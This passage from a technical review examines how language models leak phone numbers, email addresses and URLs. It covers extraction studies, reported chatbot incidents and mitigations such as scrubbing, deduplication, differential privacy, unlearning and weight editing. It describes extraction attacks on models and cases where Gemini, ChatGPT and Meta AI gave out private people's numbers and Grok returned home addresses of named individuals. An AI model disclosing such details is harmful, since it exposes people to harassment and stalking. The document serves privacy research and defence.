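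General web text is even more lopsided. Subramani and colleagues estimate that The Pile contains about 41 instances of email addresses for each instance of a North American phone number. If a model leaked every instance with equal probability, someone harvesting contact details would still collect mostly email addresses. The count of leaked instances is the right measure for estimating the size of that harvest, but someone who wants to know how likely their own phone number is to leak needs the rate.

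An attacker also cares what share of the extracted strings is real, and this share can be almost the same for different identifier types. When GPT-Neo was prompted with stock sentences, between 1.6% and 1.7% of its strings were verified for both types.

The mC4 study by Luo and colleagues gives a more extreme example. When asked for lists of contact details, the largest model produced 2,074 real phone numbers and only 140 real email addresses, but 0.28% of its phone-like strings and 0.29% of its email-like strings were real. Those percentages imply that it wrote about 740,000 phone-like strings and 48,000 email-like ones in the same number of outputs. The model wrote about one phone-like string per output but only one email-like string per 13 outputs, which explains nearly all of the difference between the counts of real phone numbers and real email addresses.

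Their test with the exact preceding text avoids most of these problems, because each person in the dataset has one email address and one phone number. It recovered email addresses more than four times as often as phone numbers. In French, which had many near-duplicate phone numbers, phone numbers led 59 to 34. Without French, email addresses led by about eight to one. But the comparison with unseen identifiers suggested that most of these recoveries were guesses, so the lead mainly shows that email addresses are easier to guess.

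### The prompt can change the order

With GPT-J, Nazare and colleagues got a different leader from each of three ways of writing the same prompt:

| Text before the identifier | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 11.3% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| English paraphrase | 3.2% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| French translation | 4.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Phone numbers had the lowest extraction rate in all seven models with the English paraphrases, and in every model and language with the translations. The owner's name usually stays in the prompt when the wording changes, and it can help a model produce an email address or a handle but not a phone number.

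Nazare and colleagues suggest that handles leak most because web pages often repeat them near usernames and mentions, while phone numbers are sparser and less predictable. That may explain the results after translation, but handles don't lead by rate in the original English.

A prompt's format can also favour one identifier type. An email header, for example, has several fields for email addresses and none for phone numbers. In the experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues, GPT-J produced 4.9 verified email addresses for every verified phone number after a blank email header, compared with 2.3 after the opening words of real emails and 1.9 after stock sentences.

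Even so, phone numbers leaked at a higher rate than email addresses in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt style. The exception was GPT-J with blank headers, where the rates were 0.43% for email addresses and 0.28% for phone numbers. These rates are for single runs, so they are much lower than the combined figures in the first table.

Attacks on named people extract email addresses much more often than phone numbers. In Nakka and colleagues' tests of GPT-J before fine-tuning, up to 256 queries containing only the person's name extracted 14.0% of email addresses and 0.5% of phone numbers.

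How much of each identifier type leaks also depends on the model. When Wang and Asokan hid identifiers in Enron messages, LLaDA restored a larger share of the email addresses than Dream did but a smaller share of the phone numbers, although both had trained on the same messages.

### Names, digits and area codes

A model can often guess an email address from a name and an employer. It can sometimes guess a phone number's area code, but not its last four digits.

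Subramani and colleagues scored the parts of each identifier separately. Pythia-6.9B produced the right area code for 12 of the 61 phone numbers without a country code, but the complete number for only 2. The researchers warn that an area code can reveal where someone lives. This is true of a memorised area code, but a Dallas area code that the model writes after a passage about a Dallas company may reveal nothing new.

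For email addresses, the model got 56 of the 214 usernames right, 66 of the domains, and both parts of 42 addresses. If success on one part were unrelated to success on the other, it would have got both right for only about 17. The model may have memorised these addresses whole, or the preceding text may have contained both the owner's name and the employer's, but the scores don't show which.

IP addresses fall between the other two types. The model reproduced the first of the four groups of digits in 32% of cases, the last in 20%, and the whole address in 14%. Subramani and colleagues attribute the decline to the model writing from left to right. An early mistake changes the text from which the model predicts the remaining digits.

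The number of phone numbers a small model appears to leak can depend on whether the test accepts anyone's number or only one particular number. Luo and colleagues gave diffusion models with 170 million and 629 million parameters the text before identifiers in the Enron emails. They found no memorised phone numbers at any of their probability thresholds, and email addresses were only slightly easier to extract. Yet the similarly small Pythia-160M produced 15 verified phone numbers and 6 verified email addresses per run after blank headers. Its output could match any of 27,262 phone numbers, so some of the 15 may have been lucky guesses. The diffusion models had to produce one particular number, which a guess would almost never do. Differences in the models' design and training may also explain part of the gap.

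### Repetition raises both types

Email signatures often repeat a phone number and an email address together. Repetition greatly increases leakage in the data of Makhlouf and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why phone numbers leak at a higher rate than email addresses, because the most repeated group makes up almost the same share of both answer keys, 5.1% of the email addresses and 5.2% of the phone numbers.

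Phone numbers also leak most among identifiers that occur about equally often. They leaked at nearly five times the rate of email addresses among identifiers with two or three occurrences, and at two and a half times the rate among those with 14 to about 50. Email addresses matched phone numbers only in the most repeated group, so type seems to make little difference once an identifier occurs about fifty times.

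Lucky guesses could explain some of the gap between phone numbers and email addresses. If every recovery of an identifier with five or fewer occurrences was a lucky guess, and guesses succeed at the same rate across the whole key, subtracting them lowers the leak rate from 4.0% to 2.5% for phone numbers and from 2.1% to 1.8% for email addresses. Phone numbers still leak more, but the gap is much smaller, and it could disappear if guesses succeed more often on the most repeated numbers.

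### Strings that only look like phone numbers

Detection errors distort the rate for phone numbers more than the rate for email addresses. Subramani and colleagues checked 250 strings that their software flagged as email addresses, and 214 were genuine. Of 250 flagged as phone numbers without a country code, only 61 were genuine.

Without this check, the answer key would have included all 250 strings of each type. If the model had reproduced none of the false ones, the rate would have fallen from 3.3% to 0.8% for phone numbers and from 19.6% to 16.8% for email addresses. The rate for email addresses would then have been 21 times the rate for phone numbers, instead of six times.

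The error can also go the other way, if the key includes common programming constants that a model reproduces easily.

Nazare and colleagues don't mention checking their 3,000 phone numbers by hand, so some of the high rates for phone numbers in their English tests could come from other strings of digits. This should be less common because they used ordinary web pages instead of computer code. Checking the 388 numbers that Llama-3.2-3B reproduced by hand would show whether its unusually high rate is real.

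### The evidence on URLs

Much less is known about URLs. Makhlouf and colleagues left them out, as did Subramani and colleagues, and Nazare and colleagues tested Twitter handles instead. The only leak rates for URLs in these studies come from Huang and colleagues' experiment with the smallest GPT-2. The three set-ups that leaked anything recovered 3, 8 and 6 of the 1,396 URLs in the key, or between 0.2% and 0.6%. URLs had the lowest rate in all three, but in one of them the difference from phone numbers (0.6% against 0.7%) could easily be chance.

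Zeng and colleagues extracted 245 email addresses, 34 URLs and 27 phone numbers from GPT-Neo without retrieval, and 66 URLs, 65 phone numbers and 20 email addresses from the retrieved mailing-list emails. These counts don't show how likely a given URL is to leak, because they give no totals for each type in the Enron emails or the mailing list, and those totals may be very different.

Adding retrieved medical conversations to the prompt reduced the email addresses attributed to GPT-Neo's training data to 2 and the phone numbers to 1, but 15 of the 34 URLs remained. These may have been links to well-known sites, which a model could write in many contexts, but this is only a guess because the paper doesn't list them.

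Some evidence suggests that models memorise URLs, though none of it gives a leak rate. Researchers extracted 50 working URLs and repeated Reddit links from GPT-2, and Satvaty and colleagues' membership signals worked slightly better for URLs than for email addresses or phone numbers.

The rule for matching URLs can change the result considerably. Suppose the private emails contain "http://www.harbourlane.example/catalogue/" and the model writes "www.harbourlane.example/catalogue". A browser would normally open the same page for both, but a strict comparison would count a miss. Comparing only the domain would count a hit, but it would also count one for any other page on the shop's website. The rule also affects the number of URLs in the key, since a page that people write in three ways could count as one URL or three.

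Huang and colleagues describe finding URLs with search patterns and counting those that occur in both sets. They don't describe any step that treats different spellings of a URL as the same. Their counts may therefore be too low, but correcting them probably wouldn't raise 6 out of 1,396 to a high rate.

Longer identifiers are also harder to reproduce exactly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it completes a 12-token URL 28% of the time and a 40-token URL 1.5% of the time. A test that requires exact matches will therefore tend to find short home page URLs and miss long links to individual documents.

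### What a leaked URL can do

Huang and colleagues base their definition of personal information partly on HIPAA, an American health privacy law that lists URLs and IP addresses as identifiers, along with phone numbers. They argue that recovering such an identifier is identity theft even if the attacker can't tell whose it is, which is hard to accept for most URLs.

URL prompts such as "Please visit our web site at" and "Visit our home page at" usually come before an address that an organisation wants the public to see. "Please call us at" may also produce a public switchboard number, but "I can be reached at" is more likely to produce one person's telephone number. Some or all of the 6 URLs from the set-up that leaked most could be company home pages, and the paper doesn't say how many led to information about an individual.

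A leaked phone number lets a stranger call or text its owner, who may keep the same number for many years. A leaked URL can be harmless or very harmful. The address of Harbour Lane Books' home page reveals nothing private, but the address of Marta Quill's personal page might connect her name to an anonymous account. A link that opens a private document without a password could be worse than a leaked phone number, because anyone with the link can read the document until its owner disables the link.

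Such links are often long and random, which makes them hard for a model to reproduce exactly. They may also have stopped working by the time someone extracts them. A useful measurement would therefore count public pages, personal pages and links that give access to something private separately. Huang et al. and Zeng et al. report only the total number of URLs.

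## Reports from chatbots in public use

People usually learn that a public chatbot is giving out their phone number only when a stranger calls and mentions where the number came from. Few cases are therefore known, and most rest on a screenshot or one person's account.

### Private numbers listed as business contacts

In August 2026, a woman wrote to a Spanish engineer on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. When he told her he was a private individual, she sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash model gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's. Pérez Colomé (2026) reported the case in the Spanish newspaper El País, in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono*, and called the man only Fernando. Between August and October, Fernando received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses, including a bicycle shop and a car wash. One woman's message about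 a gynaecological treatment showed her name and photograph, so the mistake also exposed her private information.

The source was usually Gemini Flash when Fernando could trace it. In one case, ChatGPT gave his number to a Russian man who wanted to ask a restaurant for work as a cook.

Eileen Guo described a similar case from Israel in MIT Technology Review in May 2026. Monitor published her article in Slovene as *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*. In March, a stranger asked a software engineer for help with an account at Paybox, a payment app. Gemini had given the engineer's private number as Paybox's customer support on WhatsApp. Paybox doesn't offer support on WhatsApp. When the engineer asked Gemini how to reach Paybox, it gave him someone else's number. When Guo asked, it gave her the number of a credit card company that works with Paybox.

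Guo also mentions a Reddit user who reported a month of calls from people looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. She couldn't verify his story, and he didn't answer her requests for comment. *‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026), an article in The Independent, describes what appears to be the same post, so this is probably one unconfirmed case rather than two.

In a similar mistake, Meta AI told a WhatsApp user that people could add it to group chats and gave a Business Insider reporter's phone number as its own, according to Futurism. The reporter was added to a group whose members had saved his number as "Meta AI" and were asking him questions in Spanish.

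### Correct details for named people

These wrong numbers mostly cause nuisance calls, but a chatbot that gives the right number for a named person is more dangerous because it could help a stalker. Guo reports that in April 2026 a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private phone number. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes ongoing research there by Yael Eiger and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information. After Guo's article appeared, a reporter for Gizmodo (2026) tried several chatbots, and ChatGPT gave out his address and phone number.

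*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the American privacy group EPIC, describes a larger test involving home addresses. Futurism's reporters gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 private people. Some of the prompts contained only a name followed by "address". Grok returned the current home address of at least ten of them and the current work address of four others.

Sherman asked four other chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?", and all four refused. But he didn't name anyone, so the refusals don't show what those chatbots would do if given a name. When he asked where else he could look, Gemini immediately named several websites that sell or publish people's addresses. ChatGPT named ten after one further question.

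Nobody knows how often chatbots leak personal information. DeleteMe, a company that removes customers' personal details from the web, told Guo that customers' questions about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to several thousand. About 55% of these concerned ChatGPT, 20% Gemini and 15% Claude. These are counts of customers' questions, not confirmed leaks, and the split may mostly reflect how many people use each chatbot.

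### Where the numbers could come from

A chatbot that gives out a phone number may have memorised it from its training data or found it in a live web search. In either case, the chatbot may attach the number to the wrong person because a web page listed it under the wrong name. The model may also have generated a new number that happens to belong to someone, since models generate many strings that only look like identifiers.

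There is good evidence that public chatbots can repeat memorised personal details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr and colleagues, reports a 2023 attack on the public version of ChatGPT in which 16.9% of the outputs tested contained such details. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and the company later blocked the kind of request they had used. That figure comes from a deliberate attack, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary questions reveal someone's details.

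The addresses Grok gave probably came from a live search. Futurism's screenshots show that Grok attributed at least some of them to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information.

Researchers at the security firm Aurascape told Cuthbertson that scammers post false customer service numbers in places like Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, next to phrases such as "official British Airways reservations number". A chatbot can therefore give a false number even when it copies its source correctly.

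The Israeli engineer searched for his own number and found it on a local question-and-answer site, where someone had posted it in 2015. Gemini could have memorised it from there or found it in a search. But the post doesn't explain why Gemini gave the number as Paybox's. Three queries produced three different wrong numbers, which suggests that Gemini didn't firmly link any number to Paybox. Huang, Shao and Chang similarly found that GPT-Neo had memorised many email addresses that it couldn't match to their owners.

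Fernando's case is harder to explain. Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that he has used the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots are retrieving numbers that some web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggests a model may have generated the number without any such record, because models produce some sequences of digits more often than others.

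Google also told El País that the model might have hallucinated the number, meaning it made the number up. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* includes this reply but none from OpenAI. It also reports that an ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

If the number was an invention, it was not an evenly random one. Spain has roughly 200 million possible mobile numbers. Suppose chatbots picked among them evenly, and λ is the average number of misdirected calls or messages per number. Then

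expected numbers with exactly eight contacts = 200,000,000 × e^(−λ) × λ⁸ ÷ 8!

This reaches 1 when λ is about 0.36, which means about 72 million misdirected calls and messages. Spain has fewer than 50 million inhabitants, and Fernando's eight contacts came within three months. But if one in 10,000 of the numbers a model invented were his, it would take only about 80,000 misdirected calls and messages for eight to reach him.

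ChatGPT's involvement makes it somewhat less likely that the number was invented, because two companies' models would both have to produce the same one. This is still possible, since both companies train on much of the same web text, and a number with a simple pattern might come up often in both models. An old listing would explain the overlap more easily, but not why a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant were all linked to Fernando's number. Perhaps the number once belonged to a business directory, or to a web designer whose contact details appeared on many clients' pages.

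### Evidence that would separate the causes

The simplest test is to ask again with web search turned off, which is possible for many models through a paid developer API. The other main evidence is whether the number appears in web pages or training data.

| Origin of the number | Result with web search off | Where the number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | It can still appear | In the training data, perhaps from a page that no longer exists |
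| Live web search | It should disappear | On a page the chatbot opened |
| Wrong page | It can still appear if the page was in the training data | Next to the wrong business's name |
| Invention | It can still appear | Nowhere the model saw, except by coincidence |

The tester has to repeat the question many times, because chatbots usually sample their answers. The tester also has to use the same version of the model, which may no longer be available by the time a victim complains.

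Another useful test is to ask about businesses that don't exist. If a chatbot gives Fernando's number for an invented pharmacy while search is off, the number can't have come from a wrong listing for that pharmacy. The model would be using it as a kind of default. It could still have memorised the number from an unrelated page, so the test doesn't prove that the model made it up.

Finding nothing on Google is weak evidence that a number was never online. Cheng and colleagues searched web archives and found dozens of phone numbers that their Google check had missed. A search can also miss a number that appears online with different spacing or without the country code.

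The developers have the best evidence. They can search the training data for the digits and, if they keep the records, check which pages the chatbot opened during the conversation. A single match in the training data could be a coincidence, but dozens of copies next to business names would strongly support Petrini's explanation.

### What Google measures

Developers can also test for memorisation before they release a model. Google DeepMind's Gemma team describes its method in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models that anyone can download. The team draws a large sample of passages from across the training data, gives the model 50 tokens of each, and compares its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original:

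memorisation rate = continuations that match the original ÷ all continuations

A match is exact if all 50 tokens are the same, and approximate if the edit distance between the two texts is no more than 10%. Gemma 3 models had a much lower rate of matches than earlier models. On average, approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones.

The team then ran the matching continuations through a Google tool that detects possible personal information. The tool ignores context and raises many false alarms, so it should overestimate how much personal information the outputs contain. It found none in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of its commercial models, gives the same result for Gemini 2 models.

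This result is more reassuring for email addresses than for phone numbers, because few random passages contain a phone number. *VaultGemma* (2025), a later Google report, gives the sample size for this kind of test as about a million passages. If identifiers were as common in Google's data as Subramani and colleagues estimated for The Pile, which has roughly 300 billion tokens, a million 50-token continuations would include about 2,100 email addresses but only 50 phone numbers.

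A model that leaked phone numbers at the rate of Pythia-6.9B, about 4% with the true prefix, would reproduce about two of the 50. About one test in eight would find none. The real test is even less sensitive, because the rest of the 50 tokens must match too. Google also removes some personal information from its training data, which leaves fewer identifiers to test. A better test for phone numbers would use only passages that contain one, as Subramani and colleagues did.

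Google's test also covers only memorised text, so Gemini could pass it and still give out Fernando's number, either by finding it on the web or by generating it by chance.

*VaultGemma* describes a model that Google trained with differential privacy, a method that mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the model. The team detected no memorisation in it, whereas every Gemma model without this protection had some. More recently, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering certain personal information out of the training data, as Google did for Gemma 3.

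### Data protection law

In the European Union, how easily personal details can be obtained from a model can determine whether data protection law applies to the model itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting those data directly from the model or obtaining them through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

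The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", and regulators judge each model separately. Leak rates are relevant, but an average can be misleading because the most repeated identifiers leak far more often than the rest. A model with a low average leak rate may still expose the people whose details appear most often in its training data.

Google's Gemma 3 report says in a footnote that a model memorises attributes of its training data that sometimes allow it to generate the data, but doesn't "contain" the data in the sense of holding a copy. This is a fair description of how memorisation works, but a model that fits it wouldn't necessarily be anonymous under the Board's test, which depends on how likely the data are to be obtained from the model.

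The Board's test concerns people whose data the developer used for training, so if Gemini invented Fernando's number, his case is poor evidence that the model isn't anonymous. He might have a better argument under the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, since the number isn't the pharmacy's. The privacy group noyb relied on that requirement in March 2025, when it filed a complaint against OpenAI over false and incriminating claims ChatGPT had made about a man.

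Fabbretti (2026), in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*, reports that a German court held Google responsible after its AI search accused a doctor of a crime that someone else had committed. It was the second German ruling to treat such answers as Google's own statements. A wrong phone number is much less serious than a false criminal accusation, so it is unclear whether these rulings would help someone like Fernando.

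Petrini said that Fernando could use his GDPR rights to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. A spokesperson for ClearNym, which sells data removal services, told Cuthbertson that victims "cannot order AI to forget this information" and that there is no regulatory oversight. This overstates the situation in the EU, although a right to removal doesn't guarantee that a company can carry it out. Google told Cuthbertson that it reviews all requests to remove personal content from its AI search features, and acts when it can confirm that the content appeared and broke its rules. The Reddit user said he had sent Google a legal request and heard nothing.

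Even a successful request may not stop the calls. Deleting a web page keeps a live search from finding the number there, but it doesn't help if the model has already memorised the number or made it up.

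## Experiments on preventing the leak

Developers can best protect a person's phone number by removing it from the text before training. Any later defence has to deal with a model that may already have memorised it.

### Removing identifiers from the data

Huang and colleagues tested this on the set-up that leaked the most, the fine-tuned GPT-2 with a private datastore. They replaced each identifier they detected with an end-of-document marker, a dummy such as "123-456-789", or a random public identifier of the same type.

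They also varied which parts of the system had trained on the original emails. A kNN-LM usually uses one model as both key encoder and query encoder. The key encoder turns the text in the datastore into vectors. The query encoder turns the user's text into a vector to look up, and also makes the language model's own prediction of the next token. They gave each job to a separate model, so that one could train on the original emails and the other on cleaned ones. The table shows how many identifiers leaked, with perplexity in brackets. Without any cleaning, 54 identifiers leaked and perplexity was 16.12.

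| Replacement | Both encoders cleaned | Only query encoder cleaned | Only key encoder cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-document marker | 0 (16.83) | 0 (16.24) | 16 (16.32) |
| Dummy identifier | 0 (16.51) | 0 (16.29) | 22 (16.16) |
| Random public identifier | 0 (16.38) | 1 (16.29) | 23 (16.20) |

With a clean query encoder, at most one identifier leaked, and perplexity rose by only 0.7% to 4.4%.

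Cleaning only the key encoder left 16 to 23 leaks, which came from the query encoder's own predictions. For example, if the query encoder gives each of the last four digits of Marta's number a probability of 0.9 and the mixing weight λ is 0.3, each digit still gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 with no contribution from the cleaned datastore. The system then completes the number 16% of the time (0.63⁴). An uncleaned key encoder is much safer, because its vectors only determine which datastore entries are closest, and the tokens in those entries are clean.

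Random public identifiers gave the best predictions when both encoders were clean. But they put real people's numbers into the system, which could then present them as the company's own.

These results apply only to identifiers the software detects. Huang and colleagues describe only one set of search patterns, so a number the patterns missed would probably be absent from the answer key too, and nobody would notice if it leaked. This matters because Makhlouf and colleagues found about seventeen times as many phone numbers in the Enron emails as Huang and colleagues did.

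Lukas and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their test on court cases, where cleaning reduced extraction from 23% to 0%. They used the same tagging software to clean the text and to score the leaks. They cite evidence that taggers find 97% of names in clinical notes but only 80% of care unit numbers. Even a detector that found 97% of the 27,262 phone numbers in Makhlouf and colleagues' key would miss about 800. Many of the misses may also be copies of the same number. If Marta's signature has a letter O in place of a zero, a pattern for digits will miss every copy of her number, and numbers with many copies are the most likely to leak.

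The loss in model quality depends on how much personal information the developer removes. Huang and colleagues removed three types of identifier, while Lukas and colleagues removed 21 classes of personal detail, including names. Removing those 21 classes raised perplexity on the court cases from 9 to 16. Much of that increase is hard to avoid, since masking the personal details in the unprotected model's output was enough to raise its perplexity to 14.

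Subramani and colleagues say that detectors based on language models are slightly better than search patterns but far too slow for a web-sized corpus like The Pile. Their own pattern-based detector flagged about 1.28 million strings as phone numbers without a country code, and about a million of these were probably something else. Deleting all the flagged strings would damage some computer code, but they make up less than 0.01% of the corpus. The phone numbers the detector missed are the bigger worry, and the team didn't measure how many there were.

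### Removing duplicates

Identifiers that occur many times leak most, so removing repeated text should help even when no detector recognises the identifier. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. This would fit a rate that grows with the cube of the number of copies, in which case halving the copies would cut the rate to an eighth. In Lukas and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the rate was proportional to the number of copies, so halving them would only halve it. Lukas and colleagues point out that Kandpal and colleagues studied models trained from scratch and passages of any kind, which may explain the difference.

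Kandpal and colleagues also compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). One was trained on a large collection of web text, and the other on the same collection with exact repeats of at least 50 tokens removed. The researchers generated a million samples from each model and counted the distinct 400-character passages that also occurred in the training data. The model trained on the deduplicated text produced about 20 times fewer. A survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), reports a tenfold reduction from the 2021 paper's own experiment, which measured memorisation differently.

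Deduplication mostly hinders the step in which the attacker generates candidates. For passages that the models did reproduce, ranking with a reference model worked almost as well on the deduplicated model as on the model trained without deduplication, but ranking with zlib became much less accurate.

We can learn little about phone numbers from either reduction, because a phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens. In Marta's ten-message exchange with a supplier, her signature appears 30 times because every reply quotes the earlier messages. If each message is longer than 50 tokens, the software removes the quoted copies and leaves five signatures, one for each message she wrote. But if her email program puts a ">" in front of every quoted line, the copies no longer match exactly and may all remain. Signatures on separate emails also remain, since the text around them differs.

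Near-copies also contribute to memorisation. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted artificial passages in training data and measured how well a membership test could recognise them. The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.87 when the copies each differed from the original in four tokens. Such changes can be enough to get past software that looks for 50-token repeats.

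A developer could search for repeated phone numbers directly, but that requires a detector, and a developer who has found the copies might as well delete them all. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* warns that removing duplicates isn't enough to protect data such as bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in the training data.

### Training with differential privacy

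Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training record, doesn't require anyone to find the identifiers. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, such as a single email. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results O,

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, the training software caps how far each example can change the weights and then adds random noise.

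Lukas and colleagues used an ε of 8, which they describe as similar to the values in products from Apple and Google. The guarantee sounds weak, because e⁸ is about 3,000, so adding one email could make a result up to 3,000 times as likely. It becomes almost meaningless for a number that appears in several emails. For two emails the factor is e¹⁶, or nearly nine million. But the definition describes the worst case, and the measured protection was much better. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

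| Training text | Extracted, unprotected | Extracted, protected | Picked from 100 candidates, unprotected | Picked from 100 candidates, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 70.1% | 8.3% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 28.3% | 4.3% |

Lukas and colleagues say in their summary that a protected model still leaks about 3% of personal details. That figure fits the court cases well, but the figure for the reviews is twice as high, and protection removed only about half of the leak there.

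Some of what the protected models still leak may not be memorised. On the court cases, the unprotected models leaked more as they got larger, from 9% to 23%, while the protected ones leaked about 3% at every size. That would make sense if many of the remaining hits were common names, which a model of any size could produce. The team's check against the public model can't catch every common name.

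The protected models trained on the Enron emails never produced a real phone number, though they did produce real email addresses, which are easier to guess. The protected models also never leaked a detail that occurred only once in the training data.

Differential privacy raised perplexity on the court cases from 9 to 14. Combining it with the removal of personal details brought measured extraction to 0% and gave a perplexity of 16, the same, to the nearest whole number, as removal alone. Unlike removal alone, the combination also stopped an attacker from working out which documents the model had trained on. Based on this one dataset, a company that already removes personal details could add differential privacy with little further increase in perplexity.

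### Removing one person's data later

People may ask a company to delete their details after a model has been trained on them. The most thorough response is to remove the data and retrain the model, but *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that this can expose someone else's details.

They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the result. They then ran four steps:

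1. Prompt the model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text, using greedy decoding, and collect every address that occurs in the training data.
2. Delete those addresses from the data.
3. Fine-tune the original GPT-2 again on what remains.
4. Repeat with the same 25,000 prompts until no address comes out.

The first retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that had not appeared before. This continued for several rounds, until the fourth retrained model produced none. Borkar and colleagues call this the "Onion Effect", a name from earlier work on image classifiers, because removing one layer reveals the next.

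Retraining involves some randomness, which could by itself expose different addresses. To check this, the team trained five more models on the full data. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than the models retrained on the full data. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, so the effect doesn't depend on deleting addresses that had already leaked.

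Borkar and colleagues suggest that the newly exposed addresses were already close to leaking, and the original model had assigned them higher probabilities than addresses that never leaked. Under greedy decoding, if Marta's address is the model's first choice after some prompt and a colleague's is its second, only Marta's ever appears. If hers is deleted, the colleague's takes its place. But an attacker who sampled many continuations might have found the colleague's address in the original model. The deletion may therefore have changed the order in which people's details leak more than it changed the total risk. Under the fixed prompts, the leak did eventually stop.

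Adding training data can also make a model leak more of the addresses already in its training set. The team trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, each share containing all the smaller ones. With random sampling, the model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, and the one trained on all of them leaked 283. In 41 of 45 comparisons between two models, the one trained on the larger set leaked more of the addresses from the smaller set, and in one case the increase was more than sevenfold.

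Training on similar names seems to cause some of these leaks. In another experiment, some addresses didn't leak right after the model was trained on them but did after it was trained on other people's addresses. The team identified 177 such cases, removed the later text that contained matching names, and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking. A company that tests its model for leaks and then fine-tunes it on new customer data would therefore need to test for the old identifiers again.

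These addresses leaked although each occurred only once in the data, which is a further limit on what removing duplicates can do.

Even perfect removal doesn't protect the data if someone kept the old model, as often happens with models that anyone can download. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that compares the probabilities from the model before and after removal. It extracts significantly more of the removed data than an attack on the old model alone. It works for much the same reason as calibrated perplexity: the two models differ mainly in the deleted text, so the new one is a good reference for finding what was removed.

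### Editing the trained model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change the weights directly. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) tested one such method on GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo. They collected 3,333 email addresses from the Enron emails, and 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 URLs from web pages in The Pile. They gave each model up to 200 tokens of the text before each identifier and recorded which identifiers it reproduced.

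The edit makes the model write a harmless placeholder, such as "phone_number", after the same text. First, the software works out what the model's last layer would have to produce for the placeholder to become the most likely continuation. It then spreads the change over all the layers, giving more of it to those that contributed most to the original output. In each layer, it adds the following to one table of weights:

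Δ = (V* − V₀*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

K* contains the signals that reach this table at the end of the leaking prompts. V₀* is what the table currently produces from them, and V* is what it should produce. K₀ contains the signals from ordinary Wikipedia text. Including K₀ keeps the edit small where a larger one would disturb ordinary writing.

These are the numbers of identifiers each model reproduced from 200 tokens of context, before and after the edit:

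| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | URLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 179 → 0 | 34 → 1 | 75 → 16 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 286 → 1 | 74 → 2 | 106 → 6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 537 → 0 | 161 → 5 | 168 → 2 |

Leak rates for URLs are scarce, so the "before" figures are useful in themselves. GPT-J reproduced 3.7% of the URLs, 3.6% of the phone numbers and 16.1% of the email addresses. URLs were the hardest type to remove from the GPT-Neo models.

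Ruzzetti and colleagues then edited GPT-J to prevent leaks of phone numbers, email addresses and URLs all at once. They report that leaks fell from 2,655 to 5. Their separate counts for prompts of 50, 100 and 200 tokens add up to 2,179, which is 476 fewer than the reported total. They probably counted the email addresses leaked with 100-token prompts twice, since there were 476 of those. An identifier that leaked at all three lengths is also counted three times. The reduction is over 99% with either total.

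The model lost little quality. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to 10.89, and its accuracy on three standard tests didn't change. On one version of a word-prediction test, perplexity rose more, from 5.96 to 6.48.

The edit also worked with shorter prompts and with prompts that contained only the owner's name. This needs testing because an edit can work well on the prompts used to make it but poorly on shorter ones. GRACE, a competing method, reduced GPT-J's leaked email addresses from 537 to 7 when the prompts were the same 200 tokens used for the edit, but only from 353 to 313 when they were the last 50 of those tokens.

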